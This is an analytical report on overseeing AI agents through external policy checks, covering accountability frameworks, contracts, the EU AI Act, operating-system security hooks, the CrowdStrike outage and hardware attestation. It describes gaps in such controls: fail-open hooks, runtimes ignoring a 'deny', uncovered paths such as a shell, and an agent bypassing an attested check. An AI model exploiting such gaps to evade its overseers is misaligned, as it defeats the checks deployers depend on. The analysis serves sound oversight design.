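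The customer also takes over the risk of outages. If its key system fails or responds slowly (AWS mentions delays above roughly 250 milliseconds), it may be unable to start servers or read stored files. A key system that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. AWS expects few customers to use external keys and recommends them only where regulation requires it. It reports that all customers who asked for them without such a requirement ended up choosing keys held in the cloud. A deployer that owns a fail-closed checkpoint for its agents should expect the same outage risk, because every checkpoint failure stops legitimate work and the vendor will not fix it.

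A customer can take over the storage of records with less risk to its operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a programme that lets companies keep their logs in their own storage, under their own keys, while Anthropic operates the detection. Wells Fargo says it helped shape the programme. The programme moves custody of the logs from the vendor to the deployer, which is valuable if an auditor needs them a year later. It does not give the deployer a way to check that the entries are complete, and it does not change how the model behaves.

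### One accountable party per activity

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project hosted by OASIS, the consortium behind the XACML access-control standard. It set out to stop model makers, cloud companies and application teams from blaming one another after an incident. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its board approved on 26 May, divides AI systems into five layers and adopts the principle that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM were among the contributors. Applied to the firm's agent, the layers look roughly like this:

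| Layer | What it covers | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Governance, legal compliance, rules for use | The firm forbids sending customer files to outside addresses |
| AI Information | Data, its classification and who may use it | The firm marks the customer list as confidential |
| AI Application | The application, its tools and its safety systems | Someone connects the agent to the email tool and to the policy service |
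| AI Platform | The services that host models and agent runtimes | The vendor runs the servers and keeps customers apart |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documentation of the model | The vendor documents how easily hidden instructions mislead the model |

Many failures fit this scheme well. In CoSAI's example, a customer-service chatbot follows a malicious instruction and exposes personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness, the platform provider for isolating customers from one another, the application developer for the guardrails, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data. If our firm forgot to mark its customer list as confidential and the policy service approved the email for that reason, the firm is clearly accountable.

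Accountability is harder to assign if the policy service returns "deny" and the runtime sends the email anyway. CoSAI gives providers of agent platforms "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution, and application developers a supporting role. That seems right, since the vendor's code failed. But CoSAI's table of application components lists the application developer as accountable for "application safety systems", the deploying organisation as responsible for them, and the agent platform as only a supporter. The check before the email is both a control around tool execution and an application safety system, so both assignments apply to it.

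Charts of this kind usually distinguish the responsible party, which does the work, from the accountable party, which answers for it. Making the vendor responsible and the application developer accountable would preserve the one-party rule, but the developer would then answer for code it cannot read. That split also wouldn't explain why the table lists the deploying organisation as responsible for work that happens on the vendor's servers.

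The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the firm has bought. For finished software, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, CoSAI lists application design, safety systems and orchestration among the provider's duties. The vendor is then both application developer and platform provider, so it is accountable under either reading. On an agent platform, the customer defines the agent's workflow and boundaries and configures its tools, while the provider runs the engine that coordinates them. The application developer is then the firm or a contractor it hires. Overseers most need the framework for hosted runtimes with hooks that outside tools can use. Most of these are probably agent platforms, where the framework is least clear.

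CoSAI's treatment of autonomy departs more openly from the rule that only one party should be accountable for each thing. It grades agents from level 0, where they only provide information, to level 5, where they make decisions across several domains without supervision. The user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does at levels 0 and 1, and the application developer is accountable at levels 2 and 3. At levels 4 and 5, the agent platform "assumes shared accountability" with the developer for the agent's behaviour.

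CoSAI does not break "agent behaviour" down into separate activities. It could reply that users of the framework should do this themselves, until each part has one owner. Its list of evidence can be read that way, since it names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, which is consistent if each party owns different components. But a vendor and a customer in a dispute are unlikely to agree on how to divide agent behaviour.

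An agent's autonomy level is also a poor basis for assigning accountability for this failure. The agent is roughly level 3 when an employee watches it answer suppliers during the day, and level 4 when it works overnight and an employee deals only with exceptions. If a bug makes the runtime ignore "deny", the same bug can let through a prohibited email at either time. Under CoSAI's scheme, however, the application developer is accountable for the email sent during the day, but shares accountability with the vendor for the one sent at night.

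The rule would hold if the framework treated reaching a verdict and applying it as separate activities. Whoever runs the policy service would be accountable for returning the right verdict on the information it receives, and whoever runs the runtime for supplying that information and applying the verdict. This is the old division between decision point and enforcement point, and it would make the vendor accountable for the enforcement point at every level of autonomy.

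An accountable party also needs evidence. CoSAI suggests that agent platforms provide, at a minimum, documentation of the agent's behaviour and override mechanism, plus a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor examines a service company's controls over a period of time. Whether the report covers the runtime's hooks depends on which controls the vendor submits for audit. For highly autonomous agents, CoSAI also asks for kill-switch tests every month or after each deployment. A firm could test its hook on the same schedule.

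CoSAI does not say what should happen to a party that fails. It leaves penalties, liability and remedies to law, contracts and internal policy.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, had already divided its catalogue of 247 AI control objectives among cloud providers, model providers, application providers, customers and the companies that combine these services. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, released on 22 June 2026, maps these assignments to the ten layers of an agent architecture. It adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. It also defines how accountability applies when one agent passes work to another.

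In our example the Agent Owner would presumably be the firm. A customer whose details leaked would know whom to approach without finding out whether the hook, the policy service or the model was at fault. CoSAI's scheme is better for repairing the fault, because it identifies the party whose component broke. The two approaches are compatible if the owner is accountable to people outside the arrangement and can then seek a remedy from the party at fault. Whether it can do so depends mostly on its contract with the vendor.

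### Accountable for code it cannot inspect

The main objection to these schemes is that they can make a party accountable for a control it can neither operate nor inspect. *Agentic AI* (February 2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that many agreements leave legal compliance entirely to the customer, although the supplier largely controls whether the agent behaves. It calls this "an inherent contradiction". Unless the contract explicitly grants the rights, a customer may be unable to see the agent's logs, suspend it in real time or get the supplier's help with an investigation, yet may still have to explain the agent's actions to a regulator or a court.

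Outsiders hold the deployer responsible. CoSAI (2026), in its summary of the framework, cites the case of Air Canada, which deployed a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost and had to pay about 800 dollars.

Recovering such a loss from the vendor is difficult. According to the law firm Clifford Chance, suppliers typically provide software "as is", exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer has paid. Suppose our firm pays 50,000 euros a year, and the leaked customer list costs it two million euros in claims and lost business. Even if none of the exclusions applied, a cap at one year's fees would limit recovery to 2.5% of the loss. *Spotlight on agentic AI liability*, by the law firm Bristows, finds that indemnities in agent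 contracts usually cover matters such as copyright claims rather than data theft or other agent failures.

Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* explains why older contract terms fit agents badly. These terms assume that the software produces an output and a person then decides what to do with it. It was fairly reasonable to make the customer bear the risk if the customer reviewed the output before acting on it. An agent acts first, and the person may find out afterwards.

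The objection doesn't show that deployers should escape accountability. The firm chose to use an agent, gave it access to the customer list and allowed it to write to outsiders, and it could have decided against any of these. Companies answer for outsourced payrolls and rented data centres on the same basis. Making the firm bear the whole cost is much harder to justify when it wrote a correct rule, its service returned the correct verdict, and the vendor's code did not act on that verdict. The firm could not have made that code work, though it could have avoided the product or kept the agent away from the data.

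### What a contract can add

Clifford Chance recommends that customers negotiate audit and explainability rights, warranties, wider indemnities and higher liability caps for valuable deployments. Customers could also borrow two clauses from ordinary cloud contracts, notice of changes and service levels. All of these terms have to be more specific than usual to be useful for an enforcement point.

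| Clause | What it would have to cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | The runtime's own record of each call, permission to run test calls, access for the deployer's auditor | The audit comes after the email has gone, and may rely on the vendor's records |
| Notice of changes | Any update to which events reach the hook, which fields it receives and what happens on a timeout | The vendor cannot announce a bug it does not know about |
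| Service levels | The share of tool calls that run without a verdict or against one | Somebody has to measure it, and the compensation may be small |
| Indemnities | Claims by third parties after the runtime has executed a call that the deployer refused | The deployer has to prove that its refusal arrived in time |

Cloud contracts mostly promise a percentage of uptime, which would be the wrong service level for an enforcement point because a runtime that skips the check when the policy service is slow still counts as up. A vendor would therefore meet the promise more easily with a fail-open hook than with a fail-closed one. A more suitable contract would limit the share of calls that run without a verdict, for instance to one in 20,000.

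The clauses also depend on one another. If only the vendor's log can show when a refusal arrived, the firm needs the audit right to use the indemnity for ignored refusals. The firm also needs the notice of changes, because the vendor may have changed the hook since the last audit, which could make the findings out of date.

Customers differ greatly in the terms and safeguards they can negotiate. Clifford Chance says that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to negotiate at all, although it expects suppliers' terms to improve as they did for earlier cloud software. Wells Fargo could help design the safeguards it wanted, but a firm with thirty employees has to accept the standard terms or not buy the tool. Such customers can still follow Clifford Chance's operational advice, which is to keep the agent away from sensitive systems and irreversible actions and to require a person to approve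 anything with legal or financial consequences.

Even a perfect contract works mostly through money and the threat of a dispute. That gives the vendor a reason to maintain the hook, which may well prevent more failures than any audit finds, but it doesn't let the firm stop the email.

### Singapore's guidance and the EU's AI Act

A law can give customers rights that they were unable to negotiate, but Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, does not. Clifford Chance's *Artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) classes it as soft law. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before they deploy it, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. In practice this means restricting the agent's tools and data, and choosing the points at which a person must approve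 an action. The framework also sensibly recommends that organisations settle duties with outside suppliers in their contracts, but a vendor can refuse without breaking any rule.

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Its main duties on logs and human oversight apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that answers suppliers' emails would not normally count as high-risk, so the firm in our example would have to rely on its contract and on general law, including data-protection law. If the firm used the same runtime to screen applicants, the high-risk duties would apply.

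Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that others can trace risks and monitor the systems' operation. It does not require the log to show both a policy service's verdict and what the runtime did next. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. On a hosted runtime the vendor may control most of the logs, and a separate article then places a similar duty on the provider. An auditor who comes once a year could still find that records from the first half of the year had been lawfully deleted, unless another law or the contract required the vendor to keep them longer.

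Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, to follow the provider's instructions, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. This division is fairly sensible, because the provider builds the means to intervene and the deployer chooses the people who use them. But Article 14 doesn't expressly give the deployer, or a security firm it hires, the right to have its own software check each action. A stop button that halts the whole agent could satisfy the wording about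 interruption and still be too slow to stop a single email.

Under the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. A deployer should check the consolidated text for the date for its own system.

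Article 25, which covers the supply chain, is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing a control that one party operates and another answers for. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For example, if a recruitment company builds an applicant-screening product on a vendor's agent runtime, the company is the provider, and its agreement with the vendor could include access to the runtime's logs and notice of changes to its hooks. The article leaves the details to the parties, but it gives the company a legal basis for terms that other customers have to bargain for.

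A deployer can also become the provider. If our firm uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, it changes the system's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, including those on logs and human oversight. The original vendor must then cooperate and offer reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can put that prohibition in its standard terms. A firm that ignores it would have to meet a provider's obligations to the authorities for a runtime it cannot inspect, and could not rely on Article 25 to make the vendor help.

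## What happened when operating systems and browsers owned the hooks?

Antivirus companies have depended on Microsoft for decades, much as an independent policy service depends on an agent vendor. Their products check what programs do, but the programs run on an operating system that Microsoft writes and updates, and Microsoft has security products of its own. Makers of Mac security tools have similarly depended on Apple, and makers of Chrome ad blockers on Google. All three companies have at some point reduced what outside tools could do.

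### Windows Vista and the locked kernel

In the early 2000s, antivirus products often worked by altering the Windows kernel while it ran. When a program requests a file, the kernel looks up the code that handles the request in a list called the system service table. An antivirus product could overwrite an entry in that table so that requests went first to its own code, which could block them. The antivirus maker therefore owned both the decision point and the enforcement point, and did not need Microsoft's permission.

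Attackers used the same technique to hide their files, and two products that altered the same entry could crash the computer. In the 64-bit versions of Windows, Microsoft added checks that disallow changes to the table. According to a column in eWeek, it omitted them from the 32-bit versions basically out of consideration for companies such as McAfee, whose products relied on such changes.

The checks, known as PatchGuard, caused a public dispute in 2006, shortly before the release of Windows Vista. Microsoft said Vista's new security features gave users a "baseline" of protection, while Symantec and McAfee replied that Microsoft was serving its own interests (Hines, 2006). Symantec also implied that Microsoft could get its own products past PatchGuard. The Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006) reported that by late September Microsoft was worried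 it might have to delay Vista in Europe or sell it there with weaker security.

The European Commission was concerned that Vista would give Microsoft's security software an edge over rival products. Microsoft then pledged to give rivals the same kind of kernel access as before, but McAfee complained that it had not done so, CDRinfo reported. The Dutch trade magazine Computable wrote that Microsoft had given in to pressure and the threat of more antitrust trouble by promising a programming interface for work that PatchGuard would otherwise prevent. Microsoft delivered new interfaces in 2008 with Vista's first service pack.

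PatchGuard stayed, so Microsoft won the argument about altering the kernel. But security companies could still install *drivers*, programs that run inside the kernel, and register them for events such as a process starting. Windows now determined where a driver could intervene, but the driver's code still ran with the kernel's full powers.

### A promise of equal access

In a broader undertaking to the Commission in December 2009, Microsoft (2009) promised to document any Windows API that its own security products called and make it available to other companies' security products. If publishing an API openly would create a security risk, Microsoft would license it privately, without royalties and on non-discriminatory terms. It had to do this as soon as outside testers received the first sufficiently stable trial version of the software. In a statement that October, Microsoft (2009) said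 the clause responded to feedback from security companies.

This duty of parity entitles rivals to whatever interfaces Microsoft's own security products use, but it sets no minimum level of access. If Microsoft moved its own products out of the kernel, it could apparently close the kernel to everyone and still comply. After the CrowdStrike outage in 2024, a Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company could not close off Windows as Apple had closed its system, because of its agreement with the Commission. The text doesn't seem to support that, because it would only prevent Microsoft from closing the kernel to rivals while its own security products kept using interfaces there.

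Microsoft agreed not to circumvent the undertaking, to set up an internal compliance programme, and to let licensees enforce their agreements in court or through arbitration. The Commission said that it would "carefully monitor" the effect on the market, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* (2009). But Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years if it gave a year's notice, so it has been free to withdraw on those terms since December 2019.

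### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update to a CrowdStrike security product crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was far larger than that share suggests because many of the affected computers belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than five billion dollars.

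CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, used a kernel driver. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the usual reasons: a driver can observe activity across the whole system, stop a malicious process before it runs, and load early enough during boot to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. To respond to new attacks within hours, CrowdStrike also frequently sent files of detection rules to the driver without changing the driver's code.

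In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every rule up to July had a wildcard in the last field, so the software never read the missing value. One of the two rules that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a specific match there. The software read past the end of the list into invalid memory and crashed. Because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

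Several safeguards had failed by then. CrowdStrike's validation program approved the new rules because it also expected 21 values. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new driver version with the rule files current at the time, and this file came later. CrowdStrike also released the rules without a staged rollout. If it had first sent them to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

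CrowdStrike has since added the missing check on the length of the list, introduced staged rollouts and given customers control over when they receive new rules. None of these changes required it to leave the kernel. CrowdStrike treated the rule files as "configuration data" rather than code, but a file that can crash the monitor is part of the trusted computing base, so Anderson's demand for a monitor small enough to verify applies to the rule files too.

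### A partial move out of the kernel

Two months after the outage, Microsoft met security companies and government officials to discuss new ways for security products to work outside the kernel. Programs outside the kernel run in *user mode*, where a crash normally stops only the program that crashed. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) lists performance and protection against tampering among the open problems. The security company ESET set a condition: "It remains imperative that kernel access remains an option".

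ESET had a commercial interest in saying so, but independent experts shared some of the concern. Pavel Yosifovich, who trains developers in Windows internals, told CIO Dive that a kernel driver can stop a new process before it does anything, whereas user-mode software was notified only afterwards. The consultant Jeff Tang pointed out that a user-mode tool runs at the same privilege level as the malware it monitors, so each can try to shut down the other. Both were describing Windows before Microsoft had finished its replacement for kernel access.

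The replacement, the Windows endpoint security platform, went to selected partners as a private preview from July 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), a security product in user mode subscribes to events involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks system resources. Windows notifies the product of relevant events, and the product can have them blocked. This at least partly answers Yosifovich's objection, since the product is no longer limited to learning of events afterwards. Windows also has recovery mechanisms to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble at start-up.

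For these events, the enforcement point moves from the tool maker's driver to Microsoft's code, while the tool maker still makes the decision. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the transition as partial, and CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel protection. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release the first products by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI planned to follow in the first half of 2027.

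Sophos has described five kernel drivers in its product that show why moving security software entirely out of the kernel is difficult. Two intercept file and process activity, which Microsoft's new platform covers. Two intercept network traffic, which Microsoft does not list for the first release. The fifth loads early to catch malware at start-up, and Windows required such a driver before a product could register as an antivirus program and turn off Microsoft Defender.

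Dave Weston, who led operating-system security at Microsoft, expected this. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, an interview about a year after the outage, he said that the move was optional and that security products would need kernel access in the short and even medium term. He also played down its benefits, since a product in user mode can still make a computer unusable by deleting a system file. He considered releasing updates gradually more important, and CrowdStrike's own analysis supports that view.

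Microsoft has gained considerable influence over its competitors in the process. Its partner programme for security companies now requires staged updates and incident plans. Weston said a company that can't meet these requirements "can't be a partner" and loses access to the relevant systems. The companies that helped design the platform had to sign nondisclosure agreements, so for much of the project customers could learn little about what their security products might lose.

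Microsoft has also shown signs of restraint. Major rivals took part in the design, which Cimpanu describes as Microsoft's way of avoiding accusations that it favoured Defender. Weston said Microsoft treated Defender as "just another vendor", and the timetable is consistent with this, because Defender's version was due only as a preview in early 2027, after the first releases from Bitdefender and Sophos. Establishing whether access is equal would require comparing the interfaces that Defender and its rivals actually use.

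### Apple's Endpoint Security framework

Apple began restricting access to its kernel earlier. Mac security tools used to install kernel extensions, which had much the same powers and risks as Windows drivers. In macOS Catalina, released in 2019, Apple introduced the Endpoint Security framework for tools that run in user mode and began to phase out third-party kernel extensions. On Macs with Apple's own chips, a user who still wants one has to restart in recovery mode and lower the Mac's security setting.

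A tool on macOS can subscribe to two kinds of event. For a notification event, macOS reports what has happened and does not wait for a reply. For an authorisation event, such as a program about to start, the kernel suspends the operation and sends the tool a message with the process, the file and a deadline for replying. The tool replies "allow" or "deny", and the kernel applies the answer. Apple therefore owns the enforcement point and the tool maker owns the decision point, as on the new Windows platform.

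If the tool misses the deadline, macOS terminates it. This is harsher than the timeouts of agent hooks, but it shows the security company that its tool has failed. Tool makers therefore plan for the deadline. Santa, an open-source tool from Google that controls which programs may run on a Mac, sends a default answer just before time runs out. Administrators who run Santa in its strictest mode can make that answer a refusal.

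Tool makers gained a documented interface, and a bug in their code became much less likely to crash the whole computer. macOS also protects approved tools against removal by malware and can start them before other third-party programs. It numbers the messages it sends to a tool in sequence, so the tool can detect from a gap that the kernel has dropped some events. Similar numbering would help an overseer of AI agents, because most agent hooks give no comparable sign that a request is missing.

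In exchange, tool makers can act only on events that Apple has chosen to include, and they need Apple's permission to use the framework. Apple's control of a related interface for network filters, which had also replaced kernel extensions, created a security risk in 2020. In macOS Big Sur, Apple exempted about fifty of its own programs from the interface, so third-party firewalls could neither see nor block their traffic. The security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware could send data out through one of the exempt programs. Apple removed the exemption early in 2021.

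An operating system vendor can also interfere with security tools by mistake. When Apple released macOS Ventura in October 2022, some security tools lost the disk access they needed, although the settings screen still showed the permission as on. Apple fixed the bug in a later update.

Apple had made no promise to the Commission like Microsoft's. It responded to public criticism, and presumably also to the risk that companies wouldn't buy Macs if their security tools didn't work on them. This pressure was enough to make Apple reverse the firewall exemption within months, but only after outsiders had found it.

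### Chrome and Manifest V3

Chrome's dispute was over extensions that block ads and trackers. Under the older extension rules, Manifest V2, Chrome paused each web request and sent its details to the extension, which could tell Chrome to cancel or redirect it. This made the extension the decision point and Chrome the enforcement point, much like the arrangement with an agent hook.

Manifest V3, which Google proposed in late 2018, stopped most extensions from blocking network requests as they happen, though extensions can still observe them. An extension now gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome checks each request against the list and applies the result. Extension developers still write the rules, but Google now controls the individual decisions as well as their enforcement.

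Google gave speed, privacy and security as its reasons. Chrome no longer has to wait for an extension's code to run on every request, and a blocker can work without receiving a user's browsing history. Google also said in 2019 that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since the start of 2018 used the old interface.

Developers of content blockers disputed most of this. The makers of the blocker Ghostery measured the delay and found that popular blockers typically took well under a millisecond per request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that a malicious extension could still spy on users because it could still observe their requests. Raymond Hill, who develops uBlock Origin, objected that Google's initial limit of 30,000 rules was too low for a single popular filter list, and that a fixed list cannot do everything a program can. Many also noted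 that Google earns most of its revenue from advertising.

The objection about fixed lists matters most for agents. Schneider's rule against sending after reading needs a monitor that records past actions. A Chrome extension can observe one request and add a rule to block the next, but that next request may be sent before the rule takes effect.

Google postponed the change several times and raised the limit so that one extension could use up to 330,000 rules if others left room, then disabled the old extensions in 2024 and 2025. It kept an exception for extensions that an organisation installs on its employees' browsers by policy, which may still block requests with their own code. That exception fits Google's security argument, since an administrator has vouched for the extension, but it weakens the argument about speed. Users who disliked the change could move to Firefox, which still let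 extensions block requests with their own code.

The measured effect on blocking has been smaller than many critics feared. In 2025, Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos of Goethe University Frankfurt compared old and new versions of several popular blockers and found no statistically significant loss in the new versions' ability to block ads or trackers. This is good evidence about ordinary websites at the time of the test, but weaker evidence about how quickly blockers can respond when a website changes its methods. Responding quickly was one of the main reasons developers wanted to run their own code.

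### How far the comparison with agent runtimes goes

CrowdStrike's outage gives agent vendors a good reason not to let outside code run deep inside their runtimes. A policy service that answers over the network, by contrast, can't corrupt the runtime's memory, though it can return a wrong verdict or none at all. Its mistakes can still spread widely if many firms rely on it and have set their hooks to block any action it doesn't clearly approve. If a provider with a thousand customers sends out a rule that accidentally denies every email, all their agents stop sending email at once. They resume when the provider withdraws the rule, and nobody has to repair a computer by hand. Providers of policy services therefore need staged rollouts for their rules as much as for their code.

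An agent vendor could also follow Chrome and replace its hook with a list of rules that the runtime evaluates itself. This might improve our firm's simple ban on outside addresses, because no verdict could arrive late. But the firm's service would no longer receive each call, so it could not check whether an attachment came from the customer folder, and the firm would lose its own record of what the agent had attempted.

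Microsoft's undertaking suggests a more useful safeguard. A vendor with its own tool for reviewing agent actions could promise to give outside tools the same events, fields and time to respond as its own. If Apple had made such a promise and extended it to cover its other programs, its firewall exemption would have been a breach. The promise would not help if the vendor's own tool were weak, and it would require nothing of a vendor that did not review agent actions. Microsoft accepted its duty under pressure from a competition authority, and agent vendors may not face the same pressure.

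Antivirus products mostly look for malware that strangers wrote, so a detection does not usually embarrass Microsoft. But an agent vendor often made the model as well, and each blocked action may be evidence against its own product. Agent runtimes also change faster than operating systems. Microsoft took 26 months to go from its meeting with security companies to general availability, while the behaviour of Codex's hooks changed within a few months.

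The biggest weakness of the comparison is that Windows, macOS and Chrome run on the customer's machine, while a vendor-hosted runtime runs on the vendor's. A company can delay an update, add a firewall outside the computer or install a different browser, and researchers can reverse-engineer the software. They found Apple's list of exempt programs in a file on their own Macs. If a hosted runtime contained a similar list, customers would have no copy to examine and would have to rely on the vendor's word or on technical proof of what the vendor's machines were running.

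## Can technical proof replace control of the enforcement point?

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, and a customer can check that statement without access to the machine. If our firm could verify this way that the vendor's runtime obeys every "deny", it might not need its own enforcement point. Vendors can also publish their code, sign their records, or open their logs for comparison with other people's. Each of these methods lets an overseer check only some of the six things it takes on trust when it relies on a hook.

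### What a signed measurement shows

*Remote attestation* is signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine is running. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure. For an agent runtime it would go like this:

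1. When the runtime starts, the processor computes a *measurement*, a hash of the runtime's code and initial configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes.
2. The firm sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, using a key whose certificate leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
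4. The firm checks the signature, checks that the number is its own (otherwise the vendor could resend an old report), and compares the measurement with that of the version it approved.

If all of this succeeds, the firm has good evidence that the approved version started up on genuine hardware. This helps the firm detect silent updates, because a new version produces a new measurement. That would be a real gain, since Copilot Studio's requests to a policy service don't identify the version of Microsoft's runtime.

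Attestation does much less for the other assumptions. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a trusted execution environment "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given", so a runtime whose hook covers email but not the shell can still pass attestation. The measurement also describes the software as it was at launch. Some chips have extra registers for components that load later, but these don't cover a script the agent writes during a task unless the runtime is designed to record it.

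The provider also decides what goes into the measurement. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, one register leaves out the full firmware file so that routine firmware changes don't disrupt customers' checks. This is sensible, but it means customers can't use that register to detect every firmware change. Some designs use "attestation" for a weaker check. The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares hashes of the model, tools and prompt inside the same process that runs the agent, and its description states that it does not measure the host. If a vendor's product worked like that, a dishonest runtime could report whatever hash the customer expected.

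### Reading the code behind the measurement

A measurement is a string of digits that doesn't show whether the runtime waits for a verdict. Somebody has to read the software to find that out. If the vendor publishes only the finished program, anyone can compute its hash, but they have to analyse machine code to learn what the program does. Source code is easier to read, but the reader then needs a *reproducible build*, a process in which everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program and therefore the same hash. Microsoft's cloud customers once had no such build for part of the system, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft ran a closed layer of software beneath their protected machines, so they had no independent value to compare with the one in the report.

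Published code and attestation together let a reviewer check whether the hook covers every path and whether the runtime enforces the verdict. The reviewer could confirm from the code that only one function sends email, that it waits for the firm's answer, and that it stops on "deny". Attestation would then show that the vendor runs the program the reviewer read. Publication helps only if someone competent reads the code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) stresses that neither publication nor attestation guarantees that the program is free of flaws or back doors.

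A whole agent runtime is probably too large to review at every update. A vendor could follow Anderson by putting the enforcement code in a small separate component that has the only mail credential and the only network route to the mail server. The vendor would publish and attest that component, and could keep the rest of the runtime secret and change it as often as it liked.

### Private Cloud Compute

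Apple has built these methods into a consumer product, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request, and to prevent even its own staff from accessing it.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a device checks part of this promise. Apple records the measurements of all PCC server software in a *transparency log*, a public record from which it can't remove entries without detection. Before sending a request, the device obtains attestations from a group of servers and encrypts the request only for those whose measurements match the log, so a server running unlisted software can't decrypt it. The servers have no remote shell and can't load new code while running. Outside researchers can inspect each release, verify the log's consistency and run the server software on a Mac, according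 to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

PCC still requires users to trust Apple in some ways. Apple can take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a phone may rely on a version that no outsider has examined, although the log prevents Apple from later denying which version it ran. Apple also writes the software on the phone that does the checking. Attested code can also be faulty. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in PCC's server software that might have let an attacker with a privileged position on the network obtain sensitive information. Apple fixed it in a later release, but servers with the flaw would have passed attestation.

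In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its heaviest work, including agents' use of tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple still approves all the software and keeps an append-only ledger of the machines. The first release of Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, gave outsiders less to verify. Google relied on an external auditor, NCC Group, and planned to add further attestation later. The audit took at least 85 person-days (NCC Group, 2025).

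PCC shows that a vendor can let outsiders verify a hosted AI service at scale. But its main guarantee is privacy, and the device only has to decide whether to send the data. Our firm wants assurance about many decisions made after that, each of which depends on a verdict from our own policy service.

### Attesting the check on an agent

A closer match is a system for proving that an agent's output passed through a particular safety check. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put a public wrapper program *f*, which contains the check, inside a trusted execution environment. The developer then loads the private agent into the wrapper. For a user's input *x* and the agent's reply *r*, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement *m* together with

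*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The user compares *m* with the hash of the public wrapper and *d* with the hash of the messages sent and received. The agent's prompts stay secret.

In trials with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud, verification exposed all 10 attempts to alter the check's code and all 200 attempts to alter a proof or a reply. Running inside the protected environment made the checks and replies 25% to 38% slower, and each proof took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. The extra 18 cents or so an hour would hardly matter to a firm worried about its customer list.

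One of the two checks that Jin and colleagues used, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. The proof that the check ran would have been equally valid for the 46% it missed. They also warn that an agent able to execute commands inside the protected environment might bypass the check, and they suggest loading agents only as prompts, without executable code. So proof that a check ran does not establish complete mediation. The firm would have to design the wrapper to provide it, which is much harder when the agent has a shell.

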